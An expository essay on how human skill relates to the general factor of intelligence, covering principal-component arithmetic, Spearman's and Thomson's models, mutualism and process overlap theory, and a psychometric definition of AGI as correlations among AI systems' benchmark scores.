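# How human skill and general intelligence correspond, and why that matters for defining artificial general intelligence

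## Skill, ability and the general factor

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how skill relates to general intelligence in people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, yet many people are highly skilled in one field and unexceptional outside it. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers face the same question whenever they treat a system's scores on a set of tests as a measure of general intelligence.

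An all-rounder scores high on every mental test she takes, including vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits and shape puzzles. A violinist plays at concert standard but scores close to average on all of those tests. A few test results reveal a good deal about how a person would do on other tests if most people resemble the all-rounder, but very little if most resemble the violinist. Both kinds of people can appear in the same data. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the paper that began this line of research, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that musical talent went together with success in every school subject he looked at, but he added in a footnote that the best musician in the school was "far from standing high intellectually".

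Skill is how well a person or system performs one kind of task, after whatever practice or training it has had. General ability is a proposed capacity that helps with every kind of mental task, though researchers dispute whether it exists as a cause of performance. A test score directly measures skill, and inferring general ability from it requires an argument. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, base that argument on novelty. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal through perception and thought. They define achievement as what a person makes of that capacity in one domain through instruction or practice, and expertise as mastery after very long practice. On these definitions, solving a hard puzzle without any practice is a sign of intelligence, while solving it after a month of drill is a sign of achievement.

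Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. People most often use the term for an AI system at the level of human intelligence. Others mean a system that can perceive, learn and act across a wide variety of tasks, and one recent definition of this sort is based on a standard classification of human abilities. Gignac and Szodorai reject the usual definitions and propose defining AGI as whatever AI systems' scores on many diverse tasks have in common. AGI would then be a pattern across a collection of systems, regardless of how high their scores are. Researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans, so a collection of rather weak AI systems could also show AGI under this definition.

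### How to extract a general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together; 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a finding called the positive manifold. The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises those correlations, whatever their cause.

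Suppose an examiner gives K tests to a large group. She rescales each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1. She then calculates the correlation between every pair of tests and puts the results in a square table. Next, she finds the set of weights, one per test, that makes the weighted sum of a person's scores vary as much as possible from person to person. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise she could increase the variance just by choosing bigger weights. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and a person's value on it is that person's general score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the same procedure in matrix terms for AI systems. The weights are the first eigenvector of the correlation table, and the component's share of the variance is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.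 That sum is K, since each test contributes a variance of 1.

The arithmetic is easy when every pair of tests correlates at the same value r. No test then deserves more weight than another, so each gets 1/√K. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of K, from the tests themselves, plus K(K − 1)r, from the pairs. The weights divide this by K, which leaves 1 + (K − 1)r, and so

share of the variance = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

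If every pair of tests correlates at r = 0.45, the first principal component accounts for 2.8/5, or 56%, of the total variance in five tests. With fifteen tests at the same correlation, its share is 7.3/15, or about 49%.

| Number of tests | Share if r = 0 | Share if r = 0.30 | Share if r = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 56% |
| 15 | 7% | 35% | 49% |
| 50 | 2% | 31% | 46% |

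The first component's share of the variance falls by seven points when the battery grows from five tests to fifteen, even though the average correlation between tests stays the same. The share equals r + (1 − r)/K, where r is the average correlation and K is the number of tests. The fall comes from the second term, which exists only because every test correlates perfectly with itself and which shrinks as tests are added. Even five uncorrelated tests yield a first component with 20% of the variance. Five tests that correlate at 0.33 and fifty that correlate at 0.45 both yield about 46%. Anyone comparing batteries of different lengths should therefore first convert each share back into an average correlation.

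In *Contribution of IQ in young adulthood to the associations of education*, a study of older people's cognition, six tests gave a first component with 39.5% of the variance. This implies an average correlation of at most 0.27, although the percentage looks close to the usual figure for intelligence tests. Krakauer's comparison also needs adjusting for the number of tests. He found a first component with 90% of the variance in five benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems), and compared it with the 66% that Ilić and Gignac (2024) obtained from twelve in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. With five benchmarks instead of twelve and the same average correlation, the 66% would become about 70%. The number of benchmarks therefore accounts for only a few points of the gap, and the rest must come from the choice of models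 and benchmarks or from the method.

Many psychologists use factor analysis instead of principal components. Factor analysis leaves out the part of each test's variance that no other test shares. When all the correlations between tests equal r, a single common factor accounts for a fraction r of the total variance, however many tests there are. Short batteries therefore don't inflate this share as they do with principal components.

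Extracting a general factor from a set of tests shows little by itself. *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?* explains that if all the correlations among a set of reliable tests are positive, every test must correlate positively with the first component. Agreement between extraction methods also shows little. Johnson et al. (2004) discuss a comparison in which general scores from different methods correlated at 0.930 to 0.999. They point to a theorem that two weighted sums of the same positively correlated tests will be nearly identical if all the weights are positive. The thresholds for a general factor are also lenient. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, describe criteria that researchers on group intelligence adopted from work on individuals, under which a general factor should explain 30 to 50% of the variance and at least twice as much as the next factor. With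 five tests, an average correlation of 0.125 is enough to reach 30%.

### What the correlations are in people

Spearman's table covered six measures: classics, French, English, mathematics, the ability to tell musical pitches apart, and musical talent. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Their mean was 0.61, which by the formula implies a first component that accounts for about 68% of the variance. But the main sample was 22 pupils at one preparatory school. Spearman then corrected for measurement error, which makes observed correlations smaller than the true ones. One of his formulas gave a correlation of 1.04, above the possible maximum, between what the school subjects had in common and what pitch and music had in common. Another gave 0.96. He settled on the mean, 1.00, and concluded that the two coincided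 entirely. The finding of positive correlations has held up better than this conclusion.

Later work gives lower and much firmer figures. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation among diverse mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor's share at 35 to 50%; Ilić and Gignac put the share at 40 to 50%. The average correlation and the general factor's share are consistent with each other, as expected from the algebra. The largest recent collection, *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026), includes 47,231 correlations from the manuals of 122 published test batteries. The average correlations between different kinds of ability, and between those abilities and mathematics skills, were all positive, and most were above 0.30.

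Published test batteries are likely to show positive correlations because their makers choose tests that correlate well with each other. *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention* deliberately included some tasks that were expected to have little connection to reasoning, and fewer than half of its correlations reached 0.1. Dominant first factors also appear outside intelligence testing. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites first factors that account for 41 to 64% of the variance in measures of cognitive ability and 40 to 50% in measures of personality, and mentions similar patterns in job satisfaction and physical ability. So the positive manifold is a solid regularity among the kinds of test that psychologists use, but the correlations alone do not show whether one general ability or several overlapping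 causes produce it.

These correlations also allow for many people like the violinist. Suppose two skills correlate at 0.45 and both are normally distributed. People two standard deviations above the mean in one skill, roughly the top 2%, will average 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in the other. But individuals vary widely, and about one in six of them will be below average in the second skill. Spearman made the same point about his musician and gave a formula for how often such cases should occur.

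### Abilities between the general and the particular

Some tests correlate more closely than others. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more with general knowledge than with mental rotation, and a single factor cannot account for this. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the standard classification of human abilities, therefore arranges them in three levels. The bottom level contains more than 70 narrow abilities, such as memory span, reading comprehension and induction. The middle level contains 17 broad abilities, each a cluster of closely correlated narrow ones, including visual processing, auditory processing, working memory and processing speed. In most versions, the top level is the general factor. Gignac and Szodorai report that the broad abilities correlate with each other at about 0.60 to 0.65, and add that some CHC theorists leave out the general factor.

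Two of the broad abilities matter most for the relation between skill and intelligence. Fluid ability is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior learning. A typical test is Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing piece. Crystallised ability is the use of knowledge and skill acquired through education and experience, and is usually measured with a vocabulary test. The two correlate strongly in people, so psychologists can often use one in place of the other without much harm. This substitution may fail for someone who has been coached on matrices or who grew up speaking another language.

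### Four meanings of "correspond"

People who say that skill and general intelligence correspond may have any of four claims in mind:

- skills correlate with one another across people;
- general ability predicts the level of skill a person reaches;
- general ability predicts how fast a person learns;
- training in one skill improves another skill, or raises general ability itself.

The claims require different evidence. A single round of testing can show that skills correlate. Showing that abler people learn faster requires measuring them repeatedly while they learn, and showing that training carries over requires an experiment with an untrained comparison group. One claim can be true of a pair of skills while another is false.

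Two skills can correlate even when training one does not improve the other, as memory span shows. Memory tests are part of the positive manifold, so a person with a good memory for digits will tend to have a good memory for other material. The typical adult can repeat about seven digits. Gignac and Szodorai describe two college students who reached 68 and 82 after about 250 hours of practice, one of whom later reached 106. Yet in a separate experiment they cite, training people's memory for digits did not improve their memory for letters. Training on digits that people saw did not even improve their memory for digits that they heard. Practice on digits therefore does not improve whatever makes digit span and letter span correlate across untrained people.

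General intelligence may not predict how well people recognise faces, even though scores on mental tests generally correlate with one another. In 2014 *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?* put the mean correlation between face recognition and general intelligence at 0.01, after allowing for range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a study compares only a narrow band of people. The true correlation may be higher. A later review, *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*, calls the evidence limited and inconsistent, criticises the reliance on university students and on intelligence tests shorter than ten minutes, and cites a correlation of 0.25 between full-scale IQ and the related skill of detecting a face. The link with mathematics is clearer. In a model fitted by Niileksela and colleagues,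 a difference of one standard deviation in the general factor went with a difference of 0.42 to 0.62 standard deviations in mathematics skills, depending on the skill.

Two invented cases show the difference between how fast people learn a skill and how well they perform it. In the first, a class learns noughts and crosses. The more able children will probably work out the unbeatable strategy sooner, but within a week everyone plays perfectly, and general ability no longer predicts how well they play. In the second, the more able students start a language course with larger vocabularies, and everyone then learns thirty words a week. General ability predicts the size of a student's vocabulary throughout the course, but not how fast it grows.

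How closely a test correlates with intelligence may depend on how much practice people have had. Alfred Binet, the French pioneer of intelligence testing, concluded that correlations between simple tests and intelligence appear on the first trial and almost vanish when the same people take the test again. Spearman, who reported Binet's conclusion, had instead found larger correlations among people with some practice, though he allowed that they might shrink again at "the higher grades of special training". Definitions of intelligence don't settle the matter. A statement on intelligence signed by 52 professors includes learning quickly among its marks, whereas CHC theory treats learning efficiency as one of 17 broad abilities, so a person could be strong in it and weak in others.

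Test scores can also rise without skills becoming more strongly correlated, because a correlation does not change when everyone gains ten points. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the positive correlations between tests (the positive manifold) weakened.

### From tested tasks to untested ones

An examiner who calls the all-rounder intelligent infers an ability from the tasks the all-rounder has done, then uses that ability to predict performance on tasks the all-rounder has not done. In people, this inference has some support from the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate positively. If all tests correlate at 0.45, each correlates with the common factor at √0.45, or 0.67. Someone two standard deviations above average on that factor can then expect to score 1.34 standard deviations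 above average on a new test of the same general kind, with a less than 4% chance of scoring below average. If all we know is that someone scored two standard deviations above average on a single test, that chance is about 16%. A spread of tests is therefore better evidence about an unseen task than one brilliant performance, whether the common factor is a real capacity or only a summary.

AI testing uses both steps. Developers run their systems on batteries of benchmarks in, say, school mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and, as Krakauer describes, people then take good results across the battery as evidence of general intelligence. The step from tasks to ability relies on the tasks being new to the test-taker. Gignac and Szodorai object that AI systems have often trained on the content of the tests, in which case a high score may reflect only achievement on those tasks. The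 step from ability to untested tasks relies on a table of correlations, and the familiar table describes how people differ from one another. No one can extract a general factor from the scores of a single person or machine, and the human table doesn't guarantee that a machine's skills will correlate as human skills do. A person who could multiply as quickly and accurately as a pocket calculator would probably have a better than average vocabulary, but the calculator has no vocabulary. To make the same inference about AI systems, researchers need correlations from AI systems, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

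## The view that one general ability lies behind many skills

Spearman took the positive correlations between tests as a sign of a single capacity that every mental task draws on. The American psychologists Arthur Jensen, John Carroll and Linda Gottfredson later defended versions of this view. Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the dimension that summarises the correlations, and anyone who accepts that the correlations exist can accept it. Psychological g is a capacity in people that produces the correlations. If this capacity exists, an increase in a person's g would raise their scores on all mental tests, with the largest gains on the tests that depend on it most.

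### Any varied set of tests will do

In Spearman's model, each test score has a part that comes from g and a specific part that belongs to that test alone. Let *a* be a test's correlation with g. If two tests share nothing except g, the correlation between them is the product of their *a*'s, so a test at 0.9 and a test at 0.6 will correlate at 0.54. This gives a check that doesn't require measuring g. Take four tests and write r₁₃ for the correlation between tests 1 and 3. Then

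r₁₃ × r₂₄ = a₁a₂a₃a₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃,

and the difference between the two products, which Spearman called the tetrad difference, should be zero apart from sampling error. In Spearman's 1904 school data, telling pitches apart correlated at 0.66 with classics and 0.54 with English, and musical talent correlated with the same subjects at 0.63 and 0.51. The two products are 0.337 and 0.340. With mathematics in place of English they are 0.337 and 0.284, a looser fit, though 22 pupils could hardly give a tight one.

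The model also explains why the choice of tests matters so little. Suppose ten tests each correlate at only 0.5 with g, and therefore at 0.25 with each other. When an examiner adds up the scores, the specific parts largely cancel while the g parts accumulate, so the total correlates at 0.88 with g. Ten other tests with the same correlations would work equally well, whatever their content. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, called this principle the "indifference of the indicator". He thought even ridiculous stunts would measure g as well as any other test, provided that they correlated with g equally strongly.

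Tests vary widely in how well they measure g. Among 114 children of about 12 or 13, Spearman found correlations with g, corrected for measurement error, of 0.89 for a test of opposites and 0.79 for recalling a story. In other studies he reviewed, judging small differences in the speed of a metronome correlated with g at only 0.32, and another test of opposites at only 0.37. The name of a test is therefore a poor guide to how well it measures g, and an examiner can find out only by giving it alongside many others. Carroll's re-analysis of more than 460 data sets, published in 1993, gave much broader evidence for the general factor, but he too acknowledged that the tests in a battery influence the factor that comes out of it. If that influence is strong, each battery produces a different g, and none of these factors is general.

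### Three batteries, one factor

Critics of the general factor expected that. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) tested their expectation with 436 adults aged 18 to 79. Most were twins who had grown up apart, or the twins' spouses and other relatives. Over a week of assessments, they took three test batteries that different groups of psychologists had built.

| Battery | Scores | Emphasis | Middle-level factors |
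|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Ability Battery | 14 | inductive reasoning, verbal knowledge | 5 |
| Hawaii Battery with Raven's matrices | 17 | nonverbal reasoning, visual patterns | 5 |
| Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale | 11 | balanced, mostly free answers | 3 |

Johnson and colleagues adjusted the scores for age and sex, grouped each battery's tests under its middle-level factors, and extracted a general factor from each battery. The three general factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with one general factor for all three batteries fitted practically as well as a model with three. The misfit statistic rose by 5.8, and a rise of 7.8 would have been significant at the 5% level. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reported a replication with five batteries.

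These correlations are between factors, after the model has removed measurement error and everything specific to single tests. People's actual total scores would correlate less strongly. For two of the ten-test batteries imagined above, the correlation would be only 0.77, even though both measure the same g. Mental ability also includes more than g. Johnson and colleagues insist that the remaining variation is not just noise, since it too is correlated across tests from different batteries. Individual tests' correlations with g ranged from 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree, to 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots.

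### Outcomes that no test was built to predict

Gottfredson examined what g predicts outside of tests. Scores on g predict success at school, occupational level and income, and Gignac and Szodorai add avoidance of fatal accidents and length of life to the list. They also report that intelligence predicts a wide array of outcomes better than any particular achievement does. Gottfredson attributed g's predictive power to the complexity of everyday life. People keep meeting problems that nobody has taught them to solve, so a capacity that helps with unfamiliar problems of every kind will affect almost everything they do.

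Among the outcomes that intelligence tests predict, school success is the weakest evidence for general ability (g), because the first tests were designed to identify children who would struggle at school. Accidents and longevity are better evidence, because the test items were not chosen to predict them and have no content in common with driving or illness. Even so, a childhood illness or a poor home could lower a person's test scores and also shorten their life, without g affecting how long they live.

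### How general ability turns into skill

Spearman's model allows for a concert violinist with average test scores, because part of each score is specific to the skill being tested. By 1927 he had also conceded that some groups of skills share more than g. Tests of arithmetic, for instance, had a good deal in common beyond g, but arithmetic and geometry did not. Their tetrad difference was −0.015, well within sampling error, and Spearman concluded that "mathematics" unites them only for convenience. In another data set, spatial tests shared a large additional factor among 172 boys and hardly any among 184 girls. He suspected that the boys had acquired it by playing with mechanical things from their second year of life.

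Raymond Cattell was the British-American psychologist who introduced the distinction between fluid and crystallised ability. According to his investment theory of 1963, people use their fluid ability to learn, and the result is crystallised ability. What someone knows or can do therefore depends on both how able they are and what they have spent time learning. As a rough illustration, suppose that an average learner gains one unit of skill per hour and an abler learner gains 1.3. After 5,000 hours at the violin, the average learner has 5,000 units. The abler learner would need about 3,850 hours to reach the same level, and would have only 650 units after 500 hours.

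This theory supports the idea of a single general ability only if fluid ability and g are the same thing. On that assumption, it predicts that the expert musician with average scores has practised more, or been taught better, than an equally good player with high scores. Among players with the same practice, those with high scores should on average be ahead. The expert's skill should also give her no advantage on an unfamiliar task unrelated to music. An average scorer who reached the top as fast as higher-scoring rivals would be some evidence against the theory, though a single case might only reflect a talent specific to music. Many such cases would be strong evidence against it.

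These predictions are useful only if researchers measure practice. Otherwise a defender can explain any mismatch afterward, as Spearman sometimes did. He described a boy who did well on the tests but badly at school, then rose from the bottom quarter of his class to the top after he was cured of worms. Another boy's teachers thought him unintelligent until they discovered that he was deaf and relied on lip-reading. Spearman also held that g alone would never make a "big man" of any sort, because drive matters so much. These explanations may all be true, but they make the theory hard to refute with individual cases.

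Investment theory can explain the odd finding that vocabulary tests can correlate more strongly with g than a test of pure reasoning does. In *Just one g*, the three vocabulary tests correlated with g at 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's matrices, a test of pure reasoning, correlated at only 0.67. Kaufman et al. (2012) found the same pattern in two other batteries, where the best single tests of g were tests of knowledge, even though fluid ability as a whole was closest to g. If people use the same ability to learn every word and fact they know, a vocabulary test samples the results of years of its use.

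Direct tests have given less support to the idea of investment. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), who favour a rival theory with two general factors, call the evidence for it limited in *More than “just 1 g”?*. They cite a 2004 study by Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle that found evidence against it, and they consider that study perhaps the most thorough test to date. The theory's originators also predicted that genes would influence fluid ability more than crystallised ability, but Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that studies have repeatedly contradicted this. Defenders have replied that schooling also feeds into knowledge, and that people with different genes end up in different learning environments. Both replies are reasonable, but they weaken the simple picture of one ability applied to whatever a person chooses to study. A general ability could still exist even if Cattell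 was wrong about how people turn it into skill.

### AGI as a pattern of correlations

Gignac and Szodorai apply the psychometric idea to machines. They define artificial intelligence as they define human intelligence, but with computational algorithms in place of perception and thought. Measuring it requires a standardised task that is new to the system and has verifiably correct answers. They define AGI as what AI systems' scores have in common, which should appear as positive correlations across several modalities, such as verbal and spatial. They reject human-level performance as the criterion because a general factor appears among people at every level of ability, so generality in the psychologist's sense can't depend on reaching a particular level. They also reject the ability to learn and act in many environments, because that is a description of intelligence and doesn't identify what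 makes it general.

Three invented systems show how far this sense of AGI departs from the ordinary one. They score 4%, 8% and 12% on programming, 6%, 10% and 14% on mathematics, and 5%, 9% and 13% on translation. Every correlation between tasks is 1, so this weak group displays AGI. Suppose three strong systems each score 99% on a different task and 90% on the other two. Every correlation is then −0.5, so the group displays no AGI, although most people would call each of its members more general than any system in the weak group. If someone adds a fourth system that scores 5% on everything, the correlations rise to about 0.99, and the group now has a general factor even though the three strong systems have not changed. A single system can only score high or low on its group's factor.

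A system may also score well because of practice rather than general intelligence. People who took a 36-question version of Raven's matrices three times, about 45 days apart, got roughly two more questions right each time, and later studies attributed such gains to familiarity and test-taking strategy rather than better reasoning. AI developers go much further in preparing their systems for tests. Gignac and Szodorai cite a review of systems for solving matrix problems that describes the standard 60 items as too few to train on. They also describe a program that used built-in algorithms to organise its solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of blocks from peg to peg. In their view, a system that came top on every benchmark after training on all of them would show general achievement at best. Ilić and Gignac use the term "artificial general ability", which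 avoids the question of whether a system's performance reflects achievement or intelligence.

The definition matches what psychologists have measured since 1904. But it does little to help judge whether a machine could take over an office job, because that depends on how well the machine performs, not on how its scores vary with those of other machines.

### From a stable factor to a single cause

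One can accept this definition of AGI without believing in psychological g, because the definition requires only correlations. The view that g is a cause requires further evidence, which the agreement between batteries does not provide. In the simplest case, the general factors of two batteries correlate perfectly whenever tests from different batteries correlate with each other as strongly, on average, as tests from the same battery do. A single capacity would have this effect, but so would many small influences, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in a passage that Tredoux (2025) quotes in *A Gaggle of Gs*, provided that each battery draws on much the same mix. All three batteries in *Just one g* included vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial puzzles. Johnson and colleagues say that their results provide no information about a biological basis for g. Nor does g's success at predicting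 outcomes show that it is a single cause. National income per head predicts life expectancy, although it is calculated from countless separate transactions.

Defenders reply that a common cause is still the simplest explanation, and that evidence from outside the test batteries also supports it. Jensen thought it "inescapable" that some general property of the nervous system lay behind the correlations, perhaps the number of neurons or the speed at which they conduct signals. Defenders often cite inspection time, the shortest exposure at which a person can reliably tell which of two lines is longer. The task needs almost no knowledge, and a typical adult manages it in about 45 milliseconds, yet Gignac and Szodorai report a correlation of about −0.50 with more complex abilities, meaning that people who need less time tend to score higher. However, processing speed and visual ability account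 for much of this correlation, and g directly accounts for only some of it.

Genetic research also supports this view. Haworth et al. (2009) refer to dozens of family, twin and adoption studies that found substantial heritability for g in the normal range. That rules out the idea that g is merely an artefact of psychologists' calculations, but it doesn't show that the genes act through one capacity. Many genes with small effects on different parts of the brain could make g just as heritable.

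Perhaps the most interesting evidence comes from a study that Gignac and Szodorai describe, in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. On days when a person's working memory was better than usual, their memory for events tended to be better too, although the abilities were less closely correlated within a person than they are between people. Something, perhaps sleep or mood, was affecting several abilities at once, but it need not be what makes some people more able than others.

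Defenders of this view make more cautious claims than the phrase "one general ability" suggests. In 1904 Spearman wrote of a common "Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature open. Jensen denied that g was a psychological process, because it appears only in differences between people. This leaves the claim that one or a few properties of the brain affect every mental task and vary from person to person. The evidence makes this plausible, but no one has been able to change such a property in people and see whether all their scores change together. Gignac and Szodorai point out that researchers could do this with AI systems by varying their processing speed and efficiency and checking whether the correlations between their abilities change.

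## The view that the general factor is a summary and not a cause

Psychologists who doubt that a single property of the brain affects every mental test have proposed three main mechanisms that would make the scores correlate, and so produce a general factor, without any general ability. Tests might share many small mental elements, abilities might help one another grow, or a few shared processes might limit performance on every test.

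Kovacs and Conway (2016) argue in *Process Overlap Theory* that g is an index like socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from a person's income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases the index, but the index has no effect on pay. If g were a cause, it would be more like a fever, which exists before anyone measures it and makes every thermometer read high. On this view, a person's separate abilities determine their general score, and the score has no effect on the abilities.

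### Tests that share elements

Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general factor (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). He imagined the mind as a large pool of small, independent elements, or "bonds". Each test draws on a random sample of them, and a person's score is the sum of the elements sampled.

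Suppose the pool has N elements, and the strength of each varies between people with a variance of 1. Test 1 draws on a share p₁ of the pool and test 2 on a share p₂. Because the samples are random, the tests will have about p₁p₂N elements in common. Only these common elements make the two scores rise and fall together, so the covariance (the unscaled version of a correlation) is p₁p₂N. The variances of the scores are p₁N and p₂N. Therefore

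correlation = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

Two tests that each draw on half the elements in a pool will correlate at √0.25, or 0.5, whatever the size of the pool. This is close to the average correlation between human mental tests.

This result has the same form as Spearman's, in which the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with g. Here √p takes the place of a test's correlation with g, so Spearman's tetrad differences should also be zero in a mind with no general ability. √p is also the test's correlation with the sum of all N elements. In Thomson's model, therefore, g is the sum of a person's elements, and a test measures g well if it draws on a large share of them. The family-tree test that correlated with g at 0.85 in *Just one g* would draw on about 72% of the elements, and the dot-tracing test, at 0.31, on about 10%.

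*Measuring mental capacity*, a sequel to the 2009 paper, shows how to fit Thomson's model to test scores. It concludes that the model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Tredoux sees this equivalence as a reason to dismiss the dispute. He argues that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and points out that Thomson did not claim it described how the mind physically operates. But a person with a high general score has more of one thing in Spearman's model and a higher total of many unrelated things in Thomson's, so under Thomson's model two people with the same total may have few strengths in common.

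Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, list three objections that Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck made to Thomson's theory. First, some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, though they should draw on few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should share most of their elements, yet they correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly. Third, if each test samples elements from all over the brain, local damage should lower every score, but it sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, judged the theory probably wrong because at least some verbal and nonverbal abilities appear to be independent in the brain.

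These objections are strongest against purely random sampling. In 1916 Thomson proposed two levels of elements, where each element at the lower level serves only one activity. Damage to the lower level could then impair a single ability. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because nobody has identified the elements or counted how many a test uses.

### Abilities that help one another grow

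Van der Maas and colleagues propose that a general factor can arise without a single underlying cause, because mental abilities help each other develop. They call this mutualism. A child with a better short-term memory, for example, can develop better strategies for solving problems, and these make short-term memory more efficient. Similarly, suppose a biologist measures the water quality and the variety of plants and fish in many small lakes, and finds that lakes that do well on one measure do well on the others. Factor analysis would give a general factor for lakes, but the biologist wouldn't need to look for a single substance behind it, because clear water helps plants, plants shelter fish, and so on.

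Their model adapts an equation that ecologists use for interacting species. The rate at which ability i grows is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over every other ability j, and

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i;
- aᵢ sets how fast it grows;
- Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing without help, because of limits such as the size of the relevant brain system;
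- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

The first term on the right describes how an ability would grow alone, slowly at first, then faster, before leveling off at K. The second term adds the growth that comes from the other abilities. The values of a, K and the starting levels differ from person to person, while M is the same for everyone.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and let the abilities grow until they stopped changing. When the limits on each ability's growth (the K's) were independent and the abilities did not help each other grow (M was zero), the final abilities were uncorrelated. The researchers then imitated a single cause by making the K's correlate at 0.5, with M still zero, and the final abilities correlated at about 0.5. In the last version, the K's were independent again, but every M was 0.05, so each ability helped the others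 grow. The final abilities again correlated at about 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted them well, though the simulation contained no such factor.

The algebra explains why. An ability stops growing when its level equals its own K plus the help it receives. For someone whose K's are all 3, the average in the simulation, this means x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x, so every ability reaches 12. Solving the equations for all sixteen abilities together gives

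xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all sixteen K's) / 1.05.

Every ability includes the same sum, so the abilities correlate at 0.51. One person may have a high sum because of unusually high limits for memory, and another because of unusually high limits for language.

The correlation is very sensitive to the average amount of help, as the same algebra shows:

| Help from each other ability (M) | Average final level | Correlation between abilities |
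|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.3 | 0.07 |
| 0.04 | 7.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.51 |
| 0.06 | 30 | 0.87 |

Above about 0.067, the abilities grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues found that the correlations stay mostly positive even when the individual M's vary a good deal and up to a fifth of them are negative. But the theory doesn't explain why the average M should be near 0.05, so the simulation shows only that mutualism could produce the human correlations.

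The model can also reproduce broad abilities. When each ability helped three related ones with a strength of 0.08 and the other twelve with a strength of 0.02, four correlated group factors appeared, with a general factor above them. Heredity is harder to account for. Tests that correlate more strongly with g also tend to be more heritable, and the model reproduces this only if the genetic influences on the K's correlate slightly, at 0.01 to 0.09. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations undermine the idea of mutualism, although they are far too weak to produce the positive manifold without mutual help.

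### Executive processes as bottlenecks

Executive processes are the mental operations that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between rules. According to process overlap theory, every test item requires some executive processes along with processes specific to its content. Different tests require overlapping sets of executive processes, so even tests with different content correlate. Tests with similar content also share specific processes, so they correlate more closely with each other (Burgoyne et al., 2022).

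Thomson's elements add up, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this only between processes of the same type. A person has to get past the executive demands of an item and also its verbal or spatial demands, and fails if any type is too weak. The chance of a correct answer is therefore a product:

P(correct) = P(managing the executive part) × P(managing the specific part).

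If the item has several kinds of specific content, each kind adds another chance to be multiplied in. Each chance rises along an S-shaped curve as the person's combined strength in the relevant processes increases relative to the item's difficulty.

Suppose two people have a 50% and a 90% chance of managing the verbal part of a test item. If both have only a 30% chance of managing the executive part, they will answer correctly 15% and 27% of the time. If both have a 95% chance, they will answer correctly about 48% and 86% of the time. The same difference in verbal skill produces a gap of 12 percentage points at 30% and 38 at 95%. When executive processes are weak, they hide differences in specific skills, so scores mostly reflect the executive processes.

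Process overlap theory therefore predicts that tests will correlate more strongly in less able groups. Thomson's model of additive elements does not predict this, and in mutualism the pattern varies with age and the strength of the interactions. Kovacs and Conway cite several studies that found stronger correlations in less able groups, including one in which g explained less of the variance in countries with higher average scores. Correlations in Austria also weakened as scores rose, which fits the prediction. However, van der Maas and colleagues concluded in 2006 that studies had not consistently replicated the effect of ability.

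The theory also predicts that people's worst performances will reveal more about their general ability than their best ones, because lapses of control cause the worst performances. In a reaction-time study by Gerald Larson and David Alderton, people's slowest responses correlated with g almost twice as strongly as their fastest responses did. A later study found no such difference among people in the top 1% of ability, which fits the theory if they rarely have such lapses.

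The neuroscientist John Duncan recorded such lapses directly. People watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one, until a plus or minus sign told them which stream to watch next. People who scored below about 85 on a test of fluid ability almost always ignored the sign, and people who scored above 100 hardly ever did. Those who ignored it had understood the task but failed to keep its goal active, since they could repeat the instructions afterwards and performed normally when the experimenter pointed out their errors after each trial.

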